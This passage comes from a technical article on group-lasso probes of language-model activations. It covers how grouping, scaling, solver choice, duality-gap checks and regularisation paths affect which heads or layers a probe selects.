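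The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+u_\ell$, where $u_\ell$ is the update that the layer adds. Most of $h_\ell$ is $h_{\ell-1}$ carried over. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites measurements by Razzhigaev and colleagues in which adjacent layers had a similarity above 0.99 after alignment by a rotation. The similarity dropped substantially once they removed the carried-over part. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) finds runs of late layers, such as layers 23 to 28 in one case, where neighbours have a cosine similarity above 0.95. The pattern isn't universal. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) finds a similarity plateau above 0.9 in the early layers of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, but not in Qwen2.5, an autoregressive one.

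Groups this similar produce the near-ties described earlier for attention heads. If layer 10 writes a property into the hidden state and later layers leave it there, every state from layer 10 onwards contains it, and small differences in noise and scale determine which one the probe uses. A claim such as "the property is in layer 17" would then have little support. Cosine similarity may overstate the problem somewhat, because hidden states of unrelated tokens also tend to point the same way, as the *Primer* notes. This common direction raises the cosine but carries no information about the label. Correlations between centred activations would be a better check.

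One remedy is to group the updates $u_\ell$ instead of the hidden states. Since $h_\ell=h_0+u_1+\dots+u_\ell$, the updates and the initial embedding $h_0$ together contain the same linear information as the hidden states, and only the penalty on a given probe changes. Suppose all layers have the same size and have not been rescaled. A probe that reads layer 16's update with weights $w$ needs one group of updates but two groups of hidden states, with weights $w$ on $h_{16}$ and $-w$ on $h_{15}$. Conversely, a probe that reads $h_{16}$ with weights $w$ needs one group of hidden states but 17 groups in the update version ($h_0$ and $u_1,\dots,u_{16}$), each with weights $w$, so its penalty is 17 times as large.

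Hidden-state groups are therefore suited to finding where a probe can read the property, and update groups to finding which layers wrote it. If many layers each add a little of the property, the update version has to keep many groups or lose part of the property.

Updates overlap far less than hidden states do, though they aren't independent. Across a large text corpus, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the updates of adjacent layers, so a layer often partly cancels what the previous one added. A probe on updates may therefore select a layer mainly because it erases something. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that in most models, updates were nearly orthogonal to the hidden state in the middle layers, then became more aligned with it and relatively smaller in later layers.

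A cruder remedy is to merge similar layers into one group. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) clusters layers by the similarity of their hidden states to decide which ones to remove. The same clusters could serve as probe groups. The probe would then identify a range of depths instead of a single layer, which is less precise but more reliable.

### How scaling changes which groups win

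Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 lets the probe make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight, and so a tenth of the penalty. Without rescaling, the penalty therefore favours groups with large activations, for reasons unrelated to the property. In language models this favours late layers, because the norm of the hidden state grows roughly exponentially with depth, according to work that the *Primer* reviews.

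The common fix is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the advantage of late layers and scales down the extreme coordinates. It also gives a unit that barely varies the same variance as every other, even if its small variation is only noise. For hidden states, standardising means that the group lasso is no longer independent of the basis, because the standard deviations change when the axes are rotated.

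Dividing all of a layer's activations by a single number avoids this. Evci and colleagues scaled each layer's activations to unit norm, which preserves the relative sizes of units within the layer, and found that this worked better than scaling each unit separately or not scaling at all. They tested this on image classifiers and measured accuracy.

Scaling each group to unit norm gives the typical unit smaller values in larger groups. Schrouff, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Anatomical or Functional Knowledge in Whole-Brain Multiple Kernel Learning Models*, used this scaling in brain decoding to give regions of different sizes an equal chance. Adding the $\sqrt{p_g}$ factor as well would correct for size twice and favour small groups.

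A more thorough approach is to orthonormalise each group, replacing its units with uncorrelated combinations of equal variance. Yuan and Lin assumed orthonormal groups. Simon and Tibshirani (2012), in *Standardization and the Group Lasso Penalty*, argue that statisticians then wrongly applied the same penalty to correlated data. Let $X_g$ be the matrix of the group's activations, with one row per training example. Up to a constant, orthonormalising replaces $\lVert w_g\rVert$ in the penalty with $\lVert X_gw_g\rVert$, the length of the group's contribution to the predictions.

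If two standardised units have a correlation of 0.9, their sum varies much more than their difference. To contribute equally to the predictions, a probe that reads the difference needs a weight vector about 4.4 times as long as one that reads the sum, so its ordinary penalty is also about 4.4 times as large. Orthonormalising the units within the group makes the two penalties equal. Groups are then selected by how much of the residual their units can jointly explain, regardless of the units' scale or correlations. Simon and Tibshirani link this to the most powerful test, among those with the right symmetry, for including a group in a regression, and their version outperformed the usual group lasso on real and simulated data. However, a direction with little variance may be mostly noise, which orthonormalising amplifies.

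This approach fails for large groups with few labels. With 500 labelled sentences, the 4,096 coordinates of a layer can usually fit any set of labels exactly. Every layer then explains the whole residual and gets the same score, so the penalty can't be used to choose between them. *Principal component-guided sparse regression* (2018) notes that the method doesn't work when a group has more variables than there are examples. Simon and Tibshirani's ridged variant, which adds regularisation within each group, is one way to relax this limit. Heads with 128 coordinates don't have this problem with 500 examples.

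The same paper rules out combining orthonormalisation with the sparse-group lasso. The lasso part would set the weights of the new combinations to zero, but each combination mixes many of the original units, so the sparsity among those units is lost. Friedman and colleagues designed their sparse-group lasso algorithm to work on groups that are not orthonormal.

Software can hide these choices. The package grpreg, which accompanies *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models* (2012), orthonormalises each group automatically. Another program may leave the activations as they are and select different groups from the same data at the same λ.

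### Overlapping groups

So far each weight has belonged to one group. Groups overlap when a researcher wants to consider both heads and whole layers, or several proposed circuits that share a head. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (Obozinski, Jacob and Vert, 2011) explains why using the same sum of lengths, with some weights appearing in more than one term, often gives the wrong result. The penalty sets whole groups to zero, and a unit goes to zero if any of its groups does. With the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, dropping the first group removes units 1 and 2, leaving only unit 3 of the second group. The penalty therefore removes a union of groups and selects the units outside it.

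That behaviour is useful when groups are nested. The sparse-group lasso is a plain penalty with overlapping groups, in which every unit belongs to its block and also forms its own group. It can remove a whole block of units or drop a single unit and keep the rest.

Obozinski and colleagues instead select unions of groups with the latent group lasso, which they had introduced in 2009. It splits the weight vector into one part per group, $w=\sum_g v^g$, where $v^g$ is zero outside group $g$, and penalises $\sum_g d_g\lVert v^g\rVert$, where $d_g$ is a chosen factor for each group. A unit keeps a nonzero weight as long as at least one of its groups is selected. In practice, one copies each shared unit into every group it belongs to, fits an ordinary group lasso, and sums the weights of each unit's copies. With groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the data then have four columns, and dropping the first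 group leaves units 2 and 3.

Obozinski and colleagues warn that the factors $d_g$ matter much more when groups overlap, because they determine which selections are possible. Consider the 32 heads of a layer in Llama-3.1-8B, plus one group for all 4,096 of their coordinates. The usual square-root factors are 11.3 for each head and 64 for the layer. Suppose the layer's weight vector has length 1. The penalty is 64 if the layer group is selected. If the same weights are split among the head groups, the penalty is at most $11.3\times\sqrt{32}=64$, and it reaches 64 only when all heads have equally long weight vectors. Including the layer group therefore accomplishes nothing. If the layer's factor were 11.3 or lower, the head groups would be useless instead. Both kinds of group can be useful only if the layer's factor is between these values, and theory doesn't determine which value to use.

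Overlapping groups also help with the earlier problem of sharing units across tasks. Jalali and colleagues (2010), cited by Obozinski and colleagues, split each task's weights into a part that uses the same selected units for every task and a part specific to that task. A unit can then be selected for all tasks or for just one.

### Clusters of correlated units

If near-duplicate units make the selection arbitrary, a researcher can put them in the same group. To do this, the researcher computes the correlations between units over many inputs, clusters units whose correlations are high in absolute value, and uses the clusters as groups. A strict correlation threshold gives many small clusters and a probe close to the lasso, while a loose threshold gives large clusters in which a lone informative unit has little chance of being selected.

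The drawback of clustering units is that a cluster may not match any component of the network. The hidden state carries over from layer to layer, so the same coordinate at neighbouring layers will often fall into one cluster. If the probe selects that cluster, there is no single location to ablate.

Schrouff and colleagues compared groupings in brain decoding by classifying the same scans with three atlases, each of which divides the brain into different regions. Their method, a sparse form of multiple kernel learning, is closely related to the group lasso because it penalises the square of the summed norms of the regions' weight vectors. When they decoded whether a person was looking at a face or a house, all three atlases gave accuracies between 96% and 100%. The classifiers used 14 of 116 regions with one atlas, 21 of 74 with another and 13 of 180 with the third, and the correlations between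 their weight maps were only 0.35 to 0.54. For the harder task of telling famous from unfamiliar faces, only two atlases gave results significantly better than chance, and the correlation between their maps was 0.17.

Thus, the grouping could still have a substantial influence on the map when accuracy was high. *A Sparse-Group Pliable Lasso* (Davoudabadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes, in an application to tumour data, that the value of a group penalty depends on how well the preset groups match the signal. Researchers can refit a network probe with a second plausible grouping to see which findings hold.

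Unlike heads and layers, clusters are formed from data. If that data includes test examples, the probe's measured accuracy may be too high. The error is worse if the clustering also uses labels, for instance by first discarding units that don't correlate with the property. Under cross-validation, the researcher has to form the clusters again within each training portion. Means, standard deviations and orthonormalising matrices also have to be computed from the training portion alone. Schrouff and colleagues followed this rule when they centred and normalised their data.

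Because unlabelled text is plentiful, a simpler solution for a language model is to compute the correlations on a separate corpus that supplies neither training nor test examples, and fix the clusters once. The groups then also stay the same across training samples, which makes repeated selections easier to compare.

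## How is the probe fitted, and are its zeros exact?

The penalised objective is convex, so every local minimum is global. The choice of algorithm still matters because, in practice, every algorithm stops before it reaches the minimum exactly. Some algorithms set the weights of weak groups to exactly zero along the way, while others only make them small, and the researcher then has to decide which weights count as zero. A published list of selected heads or layers can therefore depend on the software that produced it.

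### Proximal gradient descent

Proximal gradient descent updates all groups at once. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations, with one row per training example and one column per unit. Starting from zero weights, each iteration has five steps:

1. Multiply $X$ by the current weights to get the predictions, and compute the residual for every example.
2. Multiply the transpose of $X$ by the residuals, which gives $c_j$ for every unit.
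3. Add $t\,c_j$ to each weight, where $t$ is the step size.
4. Apply the proximal step from earlier to each group, which sets weak groups to exactly zero.
5. Move a little further in the direction of the latest change, and start the next iteration from there.

The last step is acceleration, which gives the method known as FISTA. Acceleration makes the bound on the error in the objective after $k$ iterations proportional to $1/k^2$ instead of $1/k$, so a bound 100 times as tight takes 10 times as many iterations instead of 100 times.

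For $n$ examples and $p$ units, the two matrix products take about $2np$ multiplications per iteration. A transformer with 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons has 348,160 units. With 10,000 examples, $X$ has about 3.5 billion entries, and each iteration needs about 7 billion multiplications. That much computation is manageable, but $X$ takes up 14 GB in 32-bit floats and may not fit in a graphics card's memory. R, the language of many statistical packages, stores numbers in 64 bits, which doubles the size to 28 GB.

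Correlated units slow the method down. The step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the activations vary most, so progress is slow in directions with little variation. In a group of 100 standardised units with pairwise correlations of 0.95, the direction with the most variance has about 1,900 times the variance of each direction orthogonal to it. Differences between these units may matter to the probe, but the algorithm needs many iterations to fit the weights that capture them.

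### Block coordinate descent

Block coordinate descent updates one group while the weights of all other groups stay fixed, then moves on to the next group. Yang and Hastie (2024), in *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net*, describe a version that solves each group's problem almost exactly. Let $X_g$ contain the group's columns of $X$, and let $a_g$ be the vector of correlations between the group's units and what the other groups leave unexplained. If $\lVert a_g\rVert\le\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$, the algorithm sets the whole group to zero. Otherwise, for squared loss, the new weights satisfy

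$$\Big(X_g^{T}X_g+\frac{\lambda\sqrt{p_g}}{\lVert w_g\rVert}I\Big)w_g=a_g.$$

The unknown length $\lVert w_g\rVert$ appears inside the matrix, so there is no direct formula for the solution. Yang and Hastie rotate the group's axes so that $X_g^{T}X_g$ becomes diagonal, with entries $d_i$. The rotation leaves the group lasso penalty unchanged. If $\hat a_i$ are the rotated correlations, the length $h=\lVert w_g\rVert$ is the solution of

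$$\sum_i\frac{\hat a_i^2}{(d_i h+\lambda\sqrt{p_g})^2}=1.$$

The left-hand side falls as $h$ grows, so Newton's method can find the single solution quickly. For group B in the earlier example, where every $d_i$ is 1, the equation becomes $16/(h+3.2)^2=1$. Its solution is $h=0.8$, the length of a vector of four weights that are each 0.4.

Updating a group takes about $2np_g$ multiplications, so a pass over all groups takes about as much computation as one iteration of proximal gradient descent. But most passes can skip the groups that are currently zero. If only three of the 34 layers have nonzero weights, such a pass takes less than a tenth as much computation. The algorithm also has to compute the rotation once for each group it needs to consider. This takes little computation for an attention head with 128 coordinates. For a layer of 10,240 neurons, the matrix $X_g^{T}X_g$ alone takes up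 about 0.4 GB, and computing it takes about a trillion multiplications.

With logistic loss, the algorithm replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation, solves that problem, and repeats. Yang and Hastie usually needed one to five repetitions.

Block coordinate descent therefore suits a probe with moderately sized groups, such as heads, when only a few of them end up with nonzero weights. It handles correlation within a group well because it solves for all the group's weights together. Proximal gradient descent is simpler to run on a graphics card and is a reasonable choice when the groups are whole layers or many groups keep nonzero weights. It also handles the sparse-group lasso without modification. The rotation in Yang and Hastie's method doesn't work there because it changes the lasso part of the penalty.

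Both methods have difficulty when groups are strongly correlated. Block coordinate descent may need many passes to converge on a split of the weight between two similar layers. Yang and Hastie add a ridge term to the group penalty to make the split more stable, much as the elastic net does for single units, but the added term changes the problem being solved.

### When is a zero group really out?

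The solution itself provides a test. Compute the final residual, take each group's vector of correlations $c_g$, and soft-threshold every entry by $\alpha\lambda$ to get a vector $s_g$. A group can have zero weights at the minimum only if

$$\lVert s_g\rVert\le(1-\alpha)\lambda\sqrt{p_g}.$$

For the group lasso, this is the earlier condition $\lVert c_g\rVert\le\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$. If the inequality is strict, the group is zero in every optimal probe, because all optimal probes have the same residual, even when their weights differ (Ndiaye, Fercoq and colleagues, 2016, *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Sparsity Enforcing Penalties*).

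If the two sides of the condition are equal, a zero doesn't show that the group is zero in every optimal solution. For example, if two heads are identical and the solver selects only one, the other still satisfies the condition with equality. A researcher can find such ties by listing the groups at or very near equality. This list may be longer than the list of selected groups.

### The duality gap

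The test above requires the residual at the exact minimum, but a solver only approximates that minimum. Many solvers stop when their updates become small. Yang and Hastie's solver, for example, stops when no group update changes the predictions by more than a set tolerance. But updates can also be small because the algorithm is progressing slowly, which is a real risk when units are correlated.

The duality gap is a safer measure, since it is an upper bound on how far the current objective is from its minimum. With squared loss, take the current residual and shrink it until every group satisfies the zero-group condition. Call the result $\rho$, and write $y$ for the vector of labels. The minimum of the objective is then at least

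$$\tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert y-\rho\rVert^2.$$

The gap is the current objective minus this lower bound, and it is zero at the exact solution. In the three-group example, suppose half of the 100 labels are $+1$, half are $-1$, and all weights start at zero. The objective is then 50. Group B has length 4 but its limit is 3.2, so the residual must be multiplied by 0.8. This gives a lower bound of 48 and a gap of 2. The true minimum is 49.68, so the gap overstates the starting point's error, which is 0.32.

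Computing the gap can take almost as much computation as a pass over the data, so Ndiaye and colleagues compute it only every ten passes. In regression, they also multiply the tolerance by $\lVert y\rVert^2$ so that rescaling the labels doesn't change when the solver stops.

### Removing groups before the fit ends

Ndiaye and colleagues use the same gap to remove groups during the fit. A small gap means that $\rho$ is close to the optimal residual, which limits how much any group's correlations can still change. For the group lasso with squared loss, group $g$ must be zero at the minimum if

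$$\lVert X_g^{T}\rho\rVert+\lVert X_g\rVert\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{gap}}<\lambda\sqrt{p_g},$$

where $\lVert X_g\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The solver can then delete the group's columns and continue with a smaller problem. The deletion doesn't change the answer, so this is a safe screening rule.

In the three-group example, $\lVert X_g\rVert$ is 1. At the start, the gap of 2 is too large for the test to remove any group. Group C has a length of about 2.55, well below the limit of 3.2, so the test removes it by the time the gap falls below 0.21. Group A, with length 3, is closer to the limit, and the test may not remove it until the gap is below 0.02. Correlated units make $\lVert X_g\rVert$ larger, so the gap must be even smaller before the test can remove their group.

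*GAP Safe Screening Rules for Sparse-Group-Lasso* (2016) gives a test that removes whole groups and also single units inside the remaining groups. Bao and colleagues show that such tests also work inside accelerated proximal gradient descent. Without them, the method processes every column at each iteration, including those of groups that are already zero.

Many packages instead use the strong rule, which removes more groups but can remove one that should be nonzero. After solving the problem at a penalty strength $\lambda'$, the solver moves to a slightly smaller $\lambda$ and ignores every group with $\lVert c_g\rVert<(2\lambda-\lambda')\sqrt{p_g}$. This assumes the correlations change slowly with $\lambda$, which isn't always true, so the solver must afterwards check the zero-group condition for every ignored group and put back any that violate it. With this check, the strong rule doesn't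 affect the answer either. Yang and Hastie chose it because it kept far fewer groups than the safe rules they considered and was almost always correct. *Dual Feature Reduction for the Sparse-group Lasso and its Adaptive Variant* (2024) also describes the gap-based rules as generally more conservative.

### How fast are the solvers?

Yang and Hastie timed their package, adelie, on an M1 MacBook Pro. On a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 groups of three variables, adelie took a total of 0.5 seconds to fit a group lasso, a group elastic net and a ridge regression, each at 100 values of $\lambda$. In simulations with 100 or 1,000 examples and groups of three, it was up to ten times as fast as the next fastest package. The comparison included Liang and colleagues' sparsegl, which uses compiled Fortran code and a strong rule.

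These are the developers' own benchmarks, and the datasets are small by the standards of probing. The largest has 19,937 examples and 1,395 variables, about 1/125 the size of the matrix of MLP neurons described above. Adelie was not the fastest in one simulation, a logistic regression with 1,000 examples, 5,000 groups and correlations of 0.95 between the original variables. The strong rule let in many groups from the start in that simulation, and network activations could plausibly cause the same problem.

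Yang and Hastie tried groups of 100 variables, which are closer in size to attention heads. The other packages had trouble converging, and their objective values were so far from adelie's that the researchers left out the timings. They confirmed adelie's solution using the optimality conditions. In a separate test of the update for a single group, proximal gradient methods failed to converge within 10,000 iterations as the group grew. Where they did converge, Newton's method was 10 to 1,000 times as fast. A researcher who groups units by head should therefore be wary of a package tested only on groups of three, because it may return a fit that looks finished but hasn't converged.

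Adelie solves the group lasso and the group elastic net, and sparsegl solves the sparse-group lasso. For probes with several classes, *Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification* (2012) describes a sparse-group solver with an R package. The default grouping needs checking for these probes, because Adelie's "grouped" option for several outputs uses the same row-wise groups as Head2Toe and so selects individual units.

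### Why ordinary gradient descent leaves small weights

Many researchers train probes in deep-learning software by adding the penalty to the loss and running stochastic gradient descent. This makes the weights of unneeded groups small but almost never exactly zero.

If the other weights in group A are zero, the group lasso solution gives the informative unit a weight of zero too, because the penalty's slope of 3.2 outweighs the loss's slope of 3. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a current weight of 0.001, the next gradient step changes the weight by about −0.002, to −0.001. There, the loss and the penalty both push the weight upwards, so the following step adds 0.062. The weight then takes about 27 steps to shrink back towards zero, overshoots and jumps up again. A proximal step from 0.001 would have set it to exactly zero.

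If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the weight will usually be between 0 and 0.06. A cut-off of 0.1 then correctly drops group A, while a cut-off of 0.01 usually keeps it. A smaller learning rate shrinks the jumps but doesn't remove them, and random batches add further noise. The selected set therefore depends on the cut-off, the learning rate and the stopping time, none of which appear in the objective. Evci and colleagues trained their Head2Toe probes by gradient descent, ranked the units by weight and kept a chosen fraction, which makes the cut-off an explicit choice.

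### D-Gating

Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, rewrite the penalty so that ordinary gradient descent can find the sparse solution. They replace each group's weight vector by a product of a vector $\omega_g$ and $D-1$ single numbers, called gates. With $D=2$ there is one gate per group:

$$w_g=\gamma_g\,\omega_g,\qquad\text{with penalty}\qquad\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_g\big(\lVert\omega_g\rVert^2+\gamma_g^2\big).$$

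This penalty is smooth everywhere, yet it leads to the same solutions as the group lasso without size factors. For any two non-negative numbers, half the sum of their squares is at least their product, so

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert\omega_g\rVert^2+\gamma_g^2\big)\ge\lVert\omega_g\rVert\,|\gamma_g|=\lVert w_g\rVert.$$

The two sides are equal when $\lVert\omega_g\rVert=|\gamma_g|$. If these magnitudes differ, shrinking the larger factor and growing the smaller one can lower the penalty without changing $w_g$ or the predictions. The magnitudes are therefore equal at any local minimum, where the smooth penalty equals $\lambda\sum_g\lVert w_g\rVert$. Kolb and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same local minima in terms of $w$. The group lasso objective for a probe is convex, so every local minimum of its gated version is also global.

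With more gates, the penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_g\lVert w_g\rVert^{2/D}$, which is not convex for $D>2$. This penalty produced sparser models with better accuracy in many of the paper's experiments. But it also makes zero weights a local minimum at every positive $\lambda$, so the groups a probe selects can depend on where training starts.

The test closest to a probe is a simulated linear regression with 200 examples and 40 groups of five variables, seven of them informative. Above a certain $\lambda$, 2-Gating gave the same solutions as accelerated proximal gradient descent, while ordinary gradient descent on the group lasso penalty gave a notably different path. At smaller $\lambda$, the gated factors were still unbalanced when training ended. This fits the theory behind 2-Gating, in which the imbalance decays at a rate proportional to $\lambda$.

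Kolb and colleagues also tried the method on attention heads, in a network they trained rather than probed. The network was NanoGPT, a small language model with six layers of 12 heads, trained to predict characters in Shakespeare's plays. They gated each head's value matrix. Stronger penalties removed more heads and gradually reduced accuracy. When they instead applied the group lasso penalty directly, no head's norm fell below $10^{-5}$, their threshold for zero. They then pruned those models by removing the heads with the smallest norms, using the best $\lambda$ for each level of pruning. D-Gating still removed many more heads before performance dropped substantially.

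This comparison shows that whether a group penalty removes anything can depend on the optimiser. Like the other studies that penalise a network's own weights, the comparison provides little evidence about what a frozen model encodes. Even D-Gating relies on a cut-off to remove the last tiny values, which Kolb and colleagues set at norms from about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ across their experiments.

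Gating is practical for a probe whose activations don't fit in memory because it can train on small batches. The researcher can then make one full pass over the data to compute the residual, the duality gap and the zero-group condition. These checks work for weights from any solver, so they can show whether a group below the cut-off is zero in the optimal solution.

### What to report

For other researchers to reproduce a selected set, a paper needs to state at least:

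- **The solver**, with its version and, for gradient descent, the learning rate and number of steps.
- **The tolerance** and the quantity it applies to, preferably with the final duality gap.
- **The scaling** of the activations, including whether the software standardised or orthonormalised them automatically.
- **The grouping**, with the group-size factors and the exact formula in which $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ appear.
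- **The cut-off** below which a group counted as zero, or a statement that the solver produced exact zeros.

If the paper used a cut-off, it should also report how many groups are selected at cut-offs ten times smaller and ten times larger. If the number barely changes, the choice of cut-off was harmless. If it changes a lot, the paper should report the zero-group condition for the groups between those two cut-offs.

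## How does the selection change as the penalty is relaxed?

When the penalty strength λ is large enough, every weight in the probe is zero. As λ falls, more groups usually get nonzero weights, and the resulting sequence of probes is called the regularisation path. To find a good set of groups, a researcher can compare only the sets selected on this path instead of every possible subset, as *ADMM Algorithmic Regularization Paths for Sparse Statistical Machine Learning* (2015) points out for the lasso. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B have about $10^{308}$ subsets, whereas a path computed at 100 values of λ contains at most 100.

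### Where each group enters

Start with all weights at zero and only the constant $b$ fitted. The residual is then the label minus its mean or, with logistic loss, the 0/1 label minus the share of positive examples. Let $c_g$ hold the correlations of group $g$'s units with this residual. By the zero-group condition derived earlier, the group can enter the group lasso only below

$$\lambda_g=\frac{\lVert c_g\rVert}{\sqrt{p_g}}.$$

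The path begins at $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest of these values. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no fitting. If the probe has unpenalised variables, such as sentence length, Yang and Hastie fit those first and compute $c_g$ from the residuals.

For the sparse-group lasso, λ also determines how much of each correlation survives soft-thresholding. The entry point is the solution of

$$\sum_{j\in g}\max(|c_j|-\alpha\lambda,\,0)^2=(1-\alpha)^2\lambda^2p_g.$$

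As λ grows, the left side falls to zero and the right side rises, so each group with a nonzero correlation has exactly one solution. *Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification* finds it using the fact that the left side is piecewise quadratic. When λ is between two neighbouring values of $|c_j|/\alpha$, the same units remain nonzero after thresholding, so the equation is an ordinary quadratic.

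In the three-group example with $\alpha=0.5$, one unit of group A survives, so the equation for that group reduces to $3-0.5\lambda=\lambda$, which gives $\lambda=2$. For group B, the equation is $2(2-0.5\lambda)=\lambda$, which also gives $\lambda=2$. For group C, it is $\sqrt2\,(1.8-0.5\lambda)=\lambda$, which gives $\lambda\approx1.49$.

| Group | Correlations with the label | Lasso | Sparse-group lasso ($\alpha=0.5$) | Group lasso |
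|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1.8, 1.8, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 1.49 | 1.27 |

The units in this example are orthonormal, so these are the actual entry points of all three groups. The data are the same in every column, yet A enters first under the lasso and B enters first under the group lasso. For any α, A enters at $3/(2-\alpha)$ and B at 2, so the order switches at $\alpha=0.5$. Calling one head "the most informative" because it entered first therefore partly reflects the choice of penalty.

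### Groups that enter late, and groups that leave

When units are correlated, the formula gives only the start of the path. Once a group has nonzero weights, the residual changes, which changes its correlations with every overlapping group.

In this example, a group lasso has two groups, P and U. P contains two units with a correlation of 0.9, each scaled so that its squared activations sum to 1. U contains one unit, proportional to the sum of P's units. The inner products with the label are 2 for U's unit and 2.17 and 1.73 for P's units. The label thus depends on the difference between P's units, which U lacks, as well as on their sum.

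| λ | Selected groups |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | none |
| 1 to 2 | U |
| 0.94 to 1 | U and P |
| below 0.94 | P |

Without U, group P would enter at λ = 1.96. But U enters slightly earlier and explains most of what P could contribute. While only U is selected, the squared length of P's correlation vector is $1.9\lambda^2+0.1$ and its limit is $2\lambda^2$, so P enters only when λ falls to 1. P's weights then grow quickly because the probe can use the difference between P's units. They soon cover the shared part as well, and U drops out.

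A group, such as a head, may enter late or never either because it contains little information or because it duplicates a group that is already selected. Reporting each group's own $\lambda_g$ alongside the order of entry helps to separate the two cases, because $\lambda_g$ doesn't depend on the other groups.

In some settings, a group that has been selected stays selected as the penalty is relaxed. *Estimating Multiple Weighted Networks with Node-Sparse Differences and Shared Low-Rank Structure* (2025) proves this for an overlapping group lasso that compares several networks of connections. The same holds when the units are orthonormal, but neural network activations are far from orthonormal.

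### Straight and curved paths

Let $c_g$ now denote the correlations with the current residual. At the lasso solution, $c_j=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$ for every selected unit $j$. As long as no unit enters or leaves the selection, the signs are constant and, with squared loss, the weights change linearly with λ. The lasso path is therefore piecewise linear, and an exact algorithm can move directly from one breakpoint to the next.

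The group lasso instead keeps $c_g=\lambda\sqrt{p_g}\,w_g/\lVert w_g\rVert$. The direction of $w_g$ can change as λ falls, so the weights generally follow curves. Suppose the only selected group consists of two standardised units with a correlation of 0.9. Just below the entry point, their weights are proportional to their correlations with the label. As λ approaches zero, the weights approach the unpenalised solution, where the difference between the units has 19 times as much weight relative to their sum as it had at entry. The ratio between two units' weights in a kept head therefore depends on λ.

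Following such a curve exactly is slow. *Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning* (2007) calls the path only piecewise differentiable and follows it approximately. *Piecewise Linearity of Min-Norm Solution Map* (2023) cites an algorithm that solves a system of differential equations at every step. Most software instead solves the problem at a list of λ values.

If the solution is unique, the weights change without jumps as the penalty is relaxed. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this for a constrained version of the group lasso. A newly selected group then starts with weights close to zero, so it hardly affects the predictions at first.

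### Warm starts and the grid of λ values

A solver starts at $\lambda_{\max}$, where the solution is known, then lowers λ in small steps, beginning each fit from the previous solution (a warm start). Neighbouring solutions are usually close, so each fit needs few iterations. Yang and Hastie find the benefit greatest at small λ, where a solver starting from zero takes longer to reach the optimum. Liang and colleagues note that with warm starts and the screening rules described earlier, solving for a whole sequence of λ values can be faster than solving for one.

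Warm starts don't change a unique solution, but when several solutions are equally good, they can determine which one the solver returns. If two heads are identical, block coordinate descent tends to keep the weight on whichever head received it first. A probe in the gated form described earlier can't start from zero weights, because the gradients of all its factors are zero there, so it is easier to begin at a small λ and increase it.

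The values of λ are usually evenly spaced on a log scale. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) is the closest example to a probe in the table. It fits sparse linear classifiers to the features of deep networks, but without groups. The other rows come from statistical software and simulations, and include the default settings in *Package {SGL}*, the manual by Simon, Friedman and colleagues (2012).

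| Source | Number of λ values | Smallest λ as a share of $\lambda_{\max}$ | Drop per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | 20 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Davoudabadi and colleagues | 25 | 0.005 | 20% |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 | 0.01 | 4.5% |
| *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* | 100 | 0.001 | 6.7% |

Groups can appear to enter together if their entry points are less than one penalty step apart. A researcher who cares about their order can add penalty values where the selection changes. For selection alone, a path down to 0.01 of the maximum penalty is a reasonable start, and it can stop once there are too many groups to interpret.

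Each α needs its own $\lambda_{\max}$. *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* (2026), which uses a related penalty, started from one conservative value for all α. In its simulations, half that value already set every penalised weight to zero. On a grid of 100 values down to 0.01 of the maximum, starting at twice the true $\lambda_{\max}$ wastes about 15 fits on probes that select no units.

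### How suddenly groups can enter

Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026), in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, measured how much sparsity changes between neighbouring penalty strengths in the language model OPT-1.3B. They penalised the network's own weights to prune its MLP neurons, so the study is evidence only about how sharply sparsity can change with λ, not about where a property is encoded. They applied 26 penalty strengths to six of the model's 24 MLP blocks, one block at a time, and recorded the share of neurons that each method removed.

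With a group lasso on each neuron's incoming weights, the share of neurons removed rose from 25% to 95% as λ grew by a factor of about 1.5. Each tested λ differed from the next by roughly a third, and a single step changed the share by up to 45 percentage points. The researchers' own method, which rescales the incoming weights and penalises the outgoing ones, took an almost threefold increase in λ to cover the same range, and its largest step was 17.5 points. A method with learned gates went from removing no neurons to removing all of them in one step.

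A probe need not behave like pruning, which is not a convex problem, but its selection can also change abruptly, for a simpler reason. Large groups of pure noise all have a root mean square correlation close to σ, the typical size of a chance correlation, so they enter at nearly the same λ. With orthonormal units, the group lasso selects about 5% of uninformative head-sized groups (128 units) at $\lambda=1.1\sigma$ and about 94% at $0.9\sigma$. A grid of 100 λ values down to 0.01 of the maximum has only about four values between those two points. A sudden rise in the number of selected heads may therefore mean that λ has reached the noise level.

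### Shrinkage and how to undo it

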